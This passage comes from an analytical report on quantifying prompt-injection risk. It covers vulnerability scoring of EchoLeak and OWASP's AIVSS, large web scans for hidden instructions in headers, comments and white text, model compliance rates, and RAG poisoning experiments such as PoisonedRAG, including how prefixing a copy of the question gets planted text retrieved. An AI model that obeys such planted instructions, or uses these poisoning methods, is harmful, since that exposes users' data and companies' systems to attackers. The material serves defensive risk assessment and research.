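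### Other labels for the same flaw

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes assessments based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The assessor answers a few questions in a decision tree that leads to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or monitoring it, rather than to a score. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded exploitation as "none" and automatable as "yes", meaning that an attacker could reliably automate the attack against many targets.

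The third answer, on technical impact, changed within days. OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that CISA first recorded it as "partial", on 11 June 2025. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), another copy of the record, lists it as "total" in a decision dated 14 June. Under SSVC, "total" means that the attacker gains complete control of the software or sees all the information on the system. Ravia's account could support either answer, since the attack reached everything in the model's input but nothing outside it.

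"Exploitation: none" does describe events, since it means that CISA knew of no attacks and no public exploit when it made the entry. But it is not an estimate that there will be no attacks in the coming year. It also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody has said how many mailboxes Microsoft searched for such emails or how far back its logs go. "Automatable: yes" is relevant to the number of attempts, because an attack that needs only an email is easy to repeat, but it doesn't give that number.

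The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) does estimate a probability, the chance that someone will observe exploitation of a given flaw in the next 30 days, and updates it daily. This is valuable for ordinary software because a company with thousands of unpatched flaws can start with the ones that attackers are most likely to exploit soon, even if other flaws have higher CVSS scores.

The EPSS estimates for EchoLeak are hard to interpret because they vary widely and all date from after Microsoft fixed the flaw, when the attack no longer worked. OpenCVE lists 0.13 per cent for early July 2025, 0.37 per cent for 16 July and 11.3 per cent as its current figure. GCVE lists 7.17 per cent for 16 November 2026, which is 57 times the early July figure and higher than the estimates for about 94 per cent of the flaws that EPSS covers. If the monthly chance stayed at 7.17 per cent, the chance of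 at least one observed exploitation within a year would be about 60 per cent.

EPSS may still be accurate as a forecast of recorded attempts, because people could send such emails after the fix and someone might record them. But an attempt that must fail adds nothing to a customer's expected loss. These attempts are also hard to detect from outside, because a malicious email that Copilot reads inside Microsoft's cloud leaves most of its traces with Microsoft, whereas internet sensors can detect an attack on a company's own web server. Even a perfect forecast would cover exploitation anywhere in the world, so a company would still need to estimate its own share of the attacks and the chance that one succeeds.

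### Exploitability in attack trees

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use the CVSS exploitability sub-score to estimate how feasible and likely an attack is. They analyze the same healthcare assistant as in their other study, but the sub-score replaces their 1 to 5 likelihood scores. They give each step in an attack tree the sub-score of a published flaw that resembles it. Where no published flaw fits, they adapt the values of a similar one and document why.

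The design has an advantage over scoring each flaw separately because it doesn't count the same harm twice. Stealing a user's session, for example, may be a step towards both leaking records and corrupting medical advice. Nagaraja and Bahsi score the difficulty of that step once and add the impact only at the end of each path. Their trees also show where a single control would block several paths.

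They combine steps by taking the highest score where any one step is enough and the lowest where several are needed. Like their earlier scores, the result identifies the easiest route and the hardest step but doesn't give the chance of success. They add a rule for two-stage attacks, in which the attacker gains access to the prompt channel and then injects instructions. The injection counts as low complexity if most of the ways in have low complexity, and as high complexity otherwise, including when there is a tie.

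Nagaraja and Bahsi's own example shows the problem with their tie rule. An attacker has two easy ways in, and the injection step scores 2.8. The defender then makes one of them harder. This creates a tie, which the rule counts as high complexity, so the score drops to 1.6 even though the other way in is as easy as before. Adding a difficult way in to a system that had only an easy one would have the same effect, so the system would look safer for having more ways in. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the rule conservative, but it errs on the optimistic side because higher complexity lowers the risk score.

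The scores are also a poor measure of how well a defence works. If a person has to approve the assistant's actions, user interaction changes from "none" to "required" and the exploitability of that step falls by 27 per cent, whether the reviewer catches one injection in twenty or nineteen in twenty. Bahar and Wazan found that CVSS 3.1 barely distinguishes one attack on a language model from another. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite this finding and argue that combining steps into paths solves the problem. Combining steps does produce more varied scores, but the variation comes from the access an attacker needs, not from any measurement of the model.

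### How AIVSS raises a CVSS score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to cover what CVSS leaves out about agents. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) described it as a draft, with version 1.0 expected in 2026. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and this still appears to be the latest version.

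The idea is that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act for itself. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. The assessor starts from a CVSS score and closes part of the gap between it and 10:

uplift = (10 - CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

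AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the scores of ten properties of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the two ends of each scale and OWASP's scores for two of its worked examples. In the first, an attacker injects instructions into a public-facing agent, which then uses its coding tools to infect internal systems. In the second, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the retrieval database of a public relations agent, and the agent leaks company data.

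| Factor | Earns 0 | Earns 1 | Tool misuse | Planted material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone in critical systems | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | Read-only or none | Broad and powerful | 1 | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Prompts directly drive actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | High variance, weak guardrails | 1 | 0.5 |
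| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace its reasons | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can alter its tools or code | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Sum** | | | **9.0** | **7.5** |

Tool misuse has a CVSS base score of 9.4, which is 0.6 below the maximum of 10. With OWASP's default threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, for a final score of 9.9. The planted material has a base score of 5.8 and an uplift of 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, for a final score of 8.9.

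EchoLeak has no ready AIVSS score. OWASP requires a CVSS version 4.0 base score and warns against using one from version 3.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the version 4.0 score as "pending analysis". Version 4.0 might have helped with the dispute over scope, because it replaces that metric with separate ratings for the flawed system and for the systems beyond it.

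### What the ten factors add

The factors are a good list of questions to ask about an agent. When the uplift exceeds the base score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for instance by giving it fewer tools or more human oversight, instead of concentrating on patching the flaw. This is sensible advice for prompt injection, which may never have a complete patch, and it is close to what David C recommends.

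The sum is weaker as a measurement. All ten factors count equally, so poor logging adds as much as the power to act without approval. Some factors also repeat what the base score already counts. OWASP tells assessors to rate the impact on other systems by what the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. The tool-misuse agent gets the maximum CVSS rating for that impact, then another point each for tools and for multi-agent connections.

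An agent that obeys a certain injection every time is more dangerous than one that obeys it one time in ten, but it could score lower on non-determinism because it is more predictable. In its introduction to the method, OWASP writes that the behaviour of agents requires a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the formula has no input for the share of injections that succeed.

OWASP's examples show how much the scores depend on individual judgements. OWASP gives the agent with the planted material a full point for self-modification because, it says, the agent changes its own context through retrieval. But the rubric reserves a full point for agents that can alter tools, control flow or code, and retrieval alters none of these. Giving the agent 0 for self-modification would reduce its overall score from 8.9 to 8.4. In another example, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift an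 assistant's goal gradually, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate answers. OWASP gives this assistant a full point for self-modification too, because it updates its own goal. With half a point, its overall score would fall from 7.1 to 6.7, and its rating from high to medium.

The uplift also brings the scores of different flaws closer together, which would make it harder for a security team to decide what to fix first. The CVSS base scores of OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, the scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high.

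### Threat multipliers and the mitigation floor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. OWASP sets the first two so close together because an injection is often ordinary language that anyone can reuse, and because attackers can have AI systems turn a published description into an attack. OWASP may be right about how easily an attack could spread, but that doesn't justify reading 0.97 to mean that demonstrated attacks happen 97 per cent as often as attacks already in use. EchoLeak had a demonstration and no known victims, though it is an imperfect counterexample because Microsoft fixed it before the details came out.

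The multiplier applies only to the uplift, so evidence of real attacks raises the score less when the base score is already high. For tool misuse, moving from "no known exploit" to "active exploitation" raises the score from 9.7 to 9.9. For the assistant whose goal shifts, which has a base score of 2.1, the same change raises the score from 4.7 to 7.2.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP assumes 1.00 unless the assessor can show that the defences work under realistic conditions, which puts the burden of proof in the right place. With strong mitigation, the tool-misuse score becomes

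9.92 × 0.67 = 6.65, rounded to 6.6 from the unrounded figures

This score is medium, and well below the CVSS base score of 9.4, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". The result can fall below the base score because the mitigation factor multiplies both the base score and the uplift. No flaw with strong mitigation can be rated above medium, because even a 10 becomes 6.7.

The factor can reduce the score by at most a third. A control that lets through 0.1 per cent of otherwise successful injections would leave a hundredth as many harmful events as one that lets through 10 per cent, but if both count as strong, both get a factor of 0.67. OWASP justifies the limit by saying that no mitigation can fully eliminate the residual risk from an agent's capabilities. This is a good reason for the factor never to be zero, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be two-thirds. OWASP acknowledges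 that the designers chose the value by consensus, calls it provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments.

### OWASP's warning about its own scores

OWASP says AIVSS scores are ordinal, so it tells assessors not to average them across findings. A company with one flaw scored 9.9 and another scored 3.1 should not report an average severity of 6.5, because that number describes neither flaw.

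OWASP also advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so 9.4 and 9.7 have the same priority, while 6.8 and 7.2 differ because they fall on either side of a boundary. But half a point on one factor can move a score by 0.4, as it does for the assistant whose goal shifts, so the boundary between medium and high is no more reliable than the decimals. The warning also applies to the calculation, because the formula adds the ten factor ratings, which are ordinal too, and multiplies the result.

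OWASP is developing an SSVC decision tree for agents, to be used alongside the score. The tree would lead from the answers to its questions directly to an action, without arithmetic. A company that needs an event frequency would still have to find out how often its system receives injected instructions and how often the model follows them.

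## How many web pages carry injected instructions

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for text meant to instruct a language model, then tested a sample of it on 13 models. Their results give the share of pages on the open web that carry an instruction and the probability that a model follows it, which are two factors in the formula for chance exposure.

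### From 3,963 phrases to 9,676 pages

The addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly visits billions of pages and stores what each server sends back. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 edition, which gave them pages from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers searched for fixed phrases because running a machine-learning detector on that many pages would have cost too much. They collected known wordings from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in alternatives, such as "commands" for "instructions", until they had 3,963 distinct phrases. The search found 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages.

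Many of these matches were tutorials, code samples or news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped the near-identical matches, opened representative pages in a browser and checked the unresolved ones individually. They kept a match only if it worked as an instruction to a model rather than a quotation or an explanation. However, they accepted all matches in HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends before the page itself, because such phrases are very unlikely to occur there by accident.

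That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Without the manual review, the page count would have been twice as high.

The share of pages is therefore 9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion, or about 8 per million. The study's headline figures are higher, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, because they include results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Khodayari and colleagues searched these services only for pages that matched their phrases, so the extra cases help to show what injections look like but not how common they are. The study's prevalence figures use Common Crawl alone. Mixing the sources would distort the host rate most, raising it from 11 per million to 82 per million if the combined count were divided by the number of hosts in Common Crawl.

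The rate of 8 per million is also less precise than a count of 9,676 pages suggests. If the pages were independent, the sampling error would be about 2 per cent either way. But site operators wrote most of the injections, and an operator can put the same line on every page of a site. Only 179 hosts account for 7,491 of the pages. With 285 independent hosts of equal size, the error would be about 12 per cent. Unequal sizes increase the error, and the real hosts are far from equal. In the combined data, five of the ten most common wordings each appear on only one or two hosts but on as many as 3,400 pages. A few site operators could therefore change the measured rate noticeably by editing their templates.

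### Mostly pranks and defences

The wording is repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections into 363 templates, and 54 of those cover 95 per cent of cases. The most common template, found on 2,722 pages, is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are requests for a story about a tiger or a unicorn, or for the same string repeated forever.

The next table gives the aims in the combined data. An injection can have more than one.

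| Aim | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 | 10 |

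Defensive injections include notices against using a text for training, and lines in job adverts that ask any AI writing an application to include a telltale phrase. Much of the disruption that Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive is probably defensive too, or a joke at the expense of companies that copy websites in bulk. For example, they class a line that tells the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times as system disruption. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, gives the same line the lowest of four severity levels, which it describes as playful, protective or non-malicious.

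More dangerous instructions are rare. Among the disruptive injections, 157 contain commands, such as those that delete files or database tables. Together with the 13 attempts to extract data, these injections make up 1.1 per cent of the collection.

### Headers and hidden text

About half of the injections are in HTTP headers, usually in a non-standard field such as X-AI. Others are in comments in the page's code, or in structured data written for search engines. Together these make up 70 per cent of the injections, and browsers don't display any of them. Most of the rest are in ordinary page elements, where site owners hide them with tiny type, matching colours or an overlapping element. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 as visible when they revisited the pages in January 2026.

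Whether a model receives injected instructions depends on how the software fetches and converts the page. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. Text extractors dropped the ones in a code comment and an image description. They kept the other four, including one in white text on a white background, because extractors read a page's text without applying its styling. Headers are separate from the page, so instructions in them reach a model only if the fetching tool passes on the server's whole response. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes this possibility.

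For software that reduces pages to text, 8 per million overstates the number of these instructions that reach the model. The combined data include 3,276 pages with an injection in an ordinary page element. Even if all of them came from Common Crawl, the rate would be 2.7 pages per million.

### The compliance trials

To test whether models follow these instructions, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct injections at random, each with a page where it appeared. They converted every page into four formats and asked 13 models to summarise each version, for a total of 5,200 trials. They then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

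| Format | What the model receives | Obeyed | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Text with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The code plus the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The study's headline figure of 8 per cent covers only the three smallest models on plain text (24 of 300 trials). The other groups of models followed the injected instructions in 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of plain-text trials. The 0.2 to 1.1 per cent range for structured formats is therefore best compared with the plain-text average across all models, 3.9 per cent. The 0.2 per cent figure represents only two or three of 1,300 trials.

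Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues in the page's structure. The code shows that a sentence is in a comment or in one-pixel type, whereas in plain text the sentence looks like the rest of the article. They also warn that some of the low rates reflect pages too long for the model to process. This can't explain most of the gap, since leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only from 1.1 to 1.4 per cent.

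A more important explanation may be that conversion removed some instructions before the models saw them. The 100 injections came from the whole collection, and the study doesn't report how many were still in the input after each conversion. An instruction in a header would have appeared only in the raw response, and one in a comment would have been missing from the plain text. If some trials contained no instruction, models obeyed the instructions they received more often than the table suggests.

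The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's seed-2.0-mini, flagged the injected text in 25 per cent of trials, and the small models did so in 5 per cent. In six cases, a model labelled the instruction malicious but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

### Eight pages in a million

Suppose a system reads a million pages a year, chosen at random from Common Crawl. It meets about eight that carry an instruction. The number it obeys depends on the format and the model:

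| Format and models | Obeyed | Expected number a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response, all models | 0.2% | 0.02 | 2% |
| HTML or snapshot, all models | 1.1% | 0.09 | 8% |
| Plain text, all models | 3.9% | 0.31 | 27% |
| Plain text, small models | 8.0% | 0.65 | 48% |

The last column uses the formula 1 - e^-f, which assumes the events are independent. A crawler that works through one site at a time could read the same line hundreds of times in an afternoon and then encounter no injected instructions for years.

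This calculation should use all eight pages rather than only the 2.7 whose instructions survive conversion to text. If the trials included pages that had lost their instruction, the 3.9 per cent already reflects that loss, and using 2.7 would count it twice.

The trials also give each distinct injection equal weight, but a system reading random pages would encounter the common ones far more often. In the combined data, the request for random numbers is on nearly a quarter of the pages. The expected numbers in the table are too high if models almost always ignore this request, and too low if models often comply.

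An obeyed instruction would usually produce a useless summary, or one with a line of random numbers in it, so these figures are not rates of harm. To estimate harm, the formula for chance exposure needs the share of pages with a *harmful* instruction. If instructions on Common Crawl have the same mix of aims as those in the combined data, commands and attempts to extract data appear on about 0.1 pages per million, and our system would retrieve one roughly every ten years. With a 3.9 per cent chance of obeying each one, it would obey one about every 250 years, before any other control. Promotion could also count as harmful, because it might lead a company to buy the wrong product. Including it raises the share to about one page per million and shortens the interval between obeyed instructions to about 26 years.

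Those intervals are only as reliable as the 3.9 per cent figure, which comes from models that could only write summaries. Khodayari and colleagues didn't test whether an agent with access to files would carry out a command to delete them. Most of the injections are also fixed text not adapted to a particular model, unlike the optimised attacks in laboratory tests.

### Why a real system may meet more, or fewer

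Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound on explicit text injections. The phrase search misses unfamiliar wordings, disguised text, most other languages and anything inside an image. Common Crawl has little material from behind a login, so it excludes most social media. A site could also show an instruction only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler a clean page. No public archive contains the emails and shared files that an office assistant reads.

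However, a particular system could encounter injections less often than the lower bound for the web as a whole, because no system reads pages at random. Injections are less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most common on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Rates are elevated for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even among some popular sites, and relatively low for banking and air travel. An assistant that consults only well-known news sites could therefore encounter fewer than eight injections per million pages.

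A system that screens job applicants would encounter far more injections than one that reads web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, of which roughly 1 per cent contained hidden injections. That is 10,000 per million, more than 1,200 times the rate on web pages. A recruiter whose software reads 5,000 résumés a year should expect about 50 injections, compared with 0.04 in 5,000 random web pages. This is unsurprising, since applicants know that software may read their résumés and have something to gain from influencing it.

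A company can measure its own rate by running a similar phrase search over the pages its assistant has fetched in the past year. Even finding nothing would be informative. If 100,000 independently chosen pages contained no injection that the search could detect, the true rate of such injections would probably be below 30 per million. (At that rate, a clean sample would turn up only about one time in 20.)

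### Google's 32 per cent

Google also searched Common Crawl for known injection phrases. It used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and people reviewed the results. As in the other study, most of the initial matches were harmless material about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. Google found a few aimed at stealing data or deleting files, but judged that most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

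Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no counts. The increase could be from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be hard to dismiss as chance unless most of the new cases came from one site. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of its snapshots, which range from two to three billion pages. The increase suggests growing interest, but a company can't use it to scale up the 8 per million, because that rate covers injections of every kind.

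The first study can't establish a trend either, even with its archive data. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages on which they had found injections. Of the copies they could retrieve, 66 per cent already had an injection a year earlier, 77 per cent six months earlier and 93 per cent three months earlier. These percentages would rise towards the present even if the total were constant, because the sample leaves out every injection removed before October 2025. Removals may be common. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements no longer appeared.

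### What security vendors count

Unit 42 published the share of cases with each aim, using telemetry, the data that Palo Alto Networks collects in its security work. The most common aim was irrelevant output at 28.6 per cent, followed by data destruction at 14.2 per cent and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5 per cent. The report doesn't give the number of pages the company examined or the number of injections it found, so a base rate can't be calculated from these shares.

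Unit 42's percentages can't be combined with a prevalence rate from another source. Its share for data destruction alone is 14.2 per cent, while commands of all kinds make up 1 per cent of the injections in the academic collection. The teams may have seen different pages or labelled them differently. Multiplying 8 per million by 14.2 per cent would give about one destructive page per million, but the academic data suggest about a tenth of that.

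Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using injected instructions. Its main example is a scam advert for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. This is good evidence of criminal intent, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a deployed ad-checking system. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks, and the report recommends four of its products.

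Forcepoint, another security vendor, searched its telemetry for four trigger phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten of the sites it found, one of which is also on Unit 42's list. The most alarming contains an instruction for agents with payment access to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others are hard to take seriously as attacks. One contains a request for a poem about corn, and another contains a request to include the word "cows" in the summary. A third is labeled "AI funnies", though Sewani describes it as the most technically sophisticated of the ten.

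Sewani found wording shared between sites and infers that organised groups are using common tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse. They take it as a sign that prompt injection is becoming routine rather than a series of one-off experiments, but they say their data don't show coordination. People copying a joke from one another would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

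Reports of this kind are still useful for deciding what to test. Payment instructions, for example, have turned up again. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A company whose agent can spend money should test that case, even if such pages are rare.

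### Two scans from autumn 2026

The most recent measurements come from Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. She found 7,959 sites that send headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Most of the other headers point to a file or service intended for AI systems, according to Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026). Text addressed to a machine is therefore weak evidence of an attack. For example, Unit 42's report opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces.

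Andrews found 0.14 header injections per million responses, whereas Khodayari and colleagues had earlier found 5,408 in Common Crawl, or 4.5 per million addresses. The two results are compatible if Andrews counted each site once, because those 5,408 injections came from at most 179 hosts, or 0.15 hosts per million addresses. The comparison is rough, because the number of sites doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pages, but it shows no sign of a large change in either direction.

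Signals Corps followed Andrews's scan with a scan of llms.txt files, which site owners write to guide AI systems around a site. It found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites, or 18 per million. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 64 per million, a range that includes the 11 hosts per million from October 2025.

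## Whether planted text is retrieved

Most injected instructions on the web target nobody in particular. Someone who plants a text for one company's assistant needs the search to rank it among the five or ten passages it typically passes on, ahead of everything else in the collection. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the first major experiment on this step, *PoisonedRAG*. They planted five texts for each question they chose, in collections of millions, and got the answer they wanted to more than 90 per cent of those questions. That figure can't serve as the retrieval factor for a real system, because the attacker knew the questions in advance and could already write to the collection.

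### Similarity search with three numbers

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. An employee asks about the hotel limit for a trip to Leeds, and the embedding of the question is (0.80, 0.60, 0). The software multiplies this by each passage's embedding, number by number, and adds up the results. The travel policy's embedding is (0.96, 0.28, 0), so the sum is 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28 + 0 × 0 = 0.94. Because all these embeddings have length one, the sum is the cosine similarity of the question and the passage, which is 1 when their embeddings point the same way.

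| Passage | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Travel policy | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 |
| List of approved hotels | (0.64, 0.48, 0.60) | 0.80 |
| Parking rules | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 |
| Planted instruction alone | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.36 |
| Planted instruction after a copy of the question | (0.77, 0.58, 0.28) | 0.96 |

If the software gives the model the two highest-scoring passages, these are normally the travel policy and the hotel list. The planted instruction alone scores too low to be included. With a copy of the question in front of it, the instruction ranks first and the hotel list drops out. The planted text only has to outscore the second-best genuine passage, so adding a million more passages about parking would make no difference.

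### Two conditions for a successful attack

According to Zou and colleagues, the attack succeeds only if the search retrieves the planted text for the target question and the text then leads the model to give the attacker's target answer. They wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. In the simpler version of the attack, which needs no access to the search system, the first part is a copy of the question and the second is a short false statement that supports the target answer.

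This is knowledge poisoning and not prompt injection, because the planted text contains a false claim instead of an instruction. But the same search also has to retrieve a planted instruction for it to work, and Zou and colleagues tested planted instructions too.

They used 100 factual questions for each of three collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million), both from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO (8.8 million, from the web). The search returned five texts per question. Each cell below gives the share of returned texts that were planted, then the share of questions for which PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the target answer.

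| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False statement only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Instruction that quotes the question | 73% / 62% | 99% / 93% | 75% / 71% |
| Question and false statement | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

The factor needed in the chain is the probability that at least one planted text is retrieved, which can't be lower than the average share of places filled by planted texts and is usually higher. On MS MARCO, the false statements filled only 36 per cent of the places but produced the target answer to 57 per cent of the questions, presumably because one or two planted texts were often enough.

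The success rates also owe something to the choice of five planted texts for five places, which left the model with almost nothing genuine to read. When the search returned 50 texts, at most a tenth of them could be planted, and success on HotpotQA fell to 41 per cent. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) repeated the attack and had an automated judge decide whether each answer endorsed the false claim. With five planted texts, the attack succeeded for 59 of 100 questions on Natural Questions and 77 on HotpotQA. With one, it succeeded for 42 and 35. (The judge was unsure about another 9 to 25 answers in each test.)

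Zou and colleagues tried three defences besides retrieving more texts. Paraphrasing the question before searching lowered the attack's success rates from 97, 99 and 91 per cent to 87, 93 and 79. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the planted texts all differed. A filter for unnatural-looking text couldn't catch most of the planted texts without also flagging many genuine ones.

### Who can write to the collection

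Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can add texts to the collection. They cite research suggesting that someone could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. For a company, write access determines the number of attempts a year, which is the first factor in the chain. This access differs greatly between collections.

A curated manual, a shared drive and an inbox differ in who can add text and whose questions can retrieve it. Only a few editors can change the manual, so an outsider would have to take over an editor's account or get text past a reviewer. There may be no attempt for years, but a planted passage could reach every employee who asks about its subject. Hundreds of employees can add files to the shared drive, including ones they received from suppliers and never read closely, but folder permissions limit whose questions can retrieve a planted file. Anyone who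 knows the address can write to the inbox, which makes attempts easy and frequent, although each email normally reaches only its recipient's assistant.

Outsiders can sometimes add text to a collection that they can't edit directly. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes attackers submitting product reviews or support tickets that contain instructions human reviewers can't see, which then enter a company's knowledge base. If a manual's editors paste in text from support tickets, customers can in effect add text to the manual.

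Source filters can change the retrieval factor more than any adjustment to the search. An assistant that searches only mail from colleagues won't retrieve a stranger's email unless a colleague forwards it or the stranger has taken over a colleague's account. But the filter also excludes legitimate outside mail, so the assistant can't answer a question about a supplier's invoice.

### Guessing the question

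An attacker rarely knows exactly what an employee will ask. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the question the attacker needs to know. They planted five texts per query in two small scientific collections and checked whether at least one appeared in the top ten results. The search combined keyword matching with a simple form of similarity search.

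When the planted texts contained the full query, at least one appeared in the search results for 100 per cent of queries in the SciFact collection and 91 per cent in NFCorpus. Sung and colleagues then took the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight useful words and gave the attacker only a few of those words, chosen at random. Two words, about a fifth of the query, were enough for 39.5 per cent of these queries, and four words were enough for 89.5 per cent. An attacker who guesses the subject of a query may therefore not need to know its wording. Sung and colleagues caution that their test conditions are not estimates of how often attacks happen in practice.

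They also tested a filter that rejects any document repeating too many of the query's words. When it was set to reject documents that cover at least 95 per cent of the query, with rarer words counting for more, it removed every planted text that contained the full query. But genuine answers also repeat the query's words, and on NFCorpus the filter halved a standard score of ranking quality, from 0.267 to 0.134, with no attack under way. On SciFact it lowered the score only slightly, but planted texts with only four of the query's words still got through for 78 per cent of queries. A setting strict enough to cut that to 5 per cent reduced SciFact's ranking score from 0.465 to 0.082, which would make the search almost useless.

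### From 90 per cent to 0.18 per cent

Suppose an attacker prepares an email for one question, and the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the employee asks it in roughly the expected words. If one in 500 of the employee's questions matches, the success rate per question is

0.90 × 0.002 = 0.0018, or 0.18 per cent

But the email stays in the inbox. If the employee asks 1,000 questions a year, the expected number of successes is 1.8, and the chance of at least one is about 83 per cent if the questions are independent. If the assistant searches only recent mail, and the employee asks 50 questions before the email is too old to appear, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. So an assessor needs to know how many questions match and how long planted text remains searchable.

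The attacker can make the planted text match a larger share of questions by targeting a common question, or by covering many subjects in one email, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak.

Planted text may also matter when it is retrieved for questions it wasn't written for. Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 questions unrelated to their targets and found that planted texts influenced retrieval for 0.3 per cent of them but changed none of the answers. A false claim about one subject rarely changes an answer about another, but an instruction to forward the employee's correspondence could work whatever question it was retrieved for. A count of every planted text retrieved, such as the one in *ToxicRAG* (2026), is therefore the right measure for injected instructions, but it can overstate the danger of false claims because it includes texts made for other questions.

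### One malicious email in a real mailbox

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested injected instructions on 11 public collections, with one planted text per question and a search that returned five results. The search never retrieved a planted text that contained only the instruction. Putting a copy of the question before the instruction helped, but much less reliably than it had for Zou and colleagues, and on one collection it worked only about 20 per cent of the time. This is probably because a false statement about the question's subject already resembles the question, whereas an unrelated instruction makes the text's embedding less similar to the question's.

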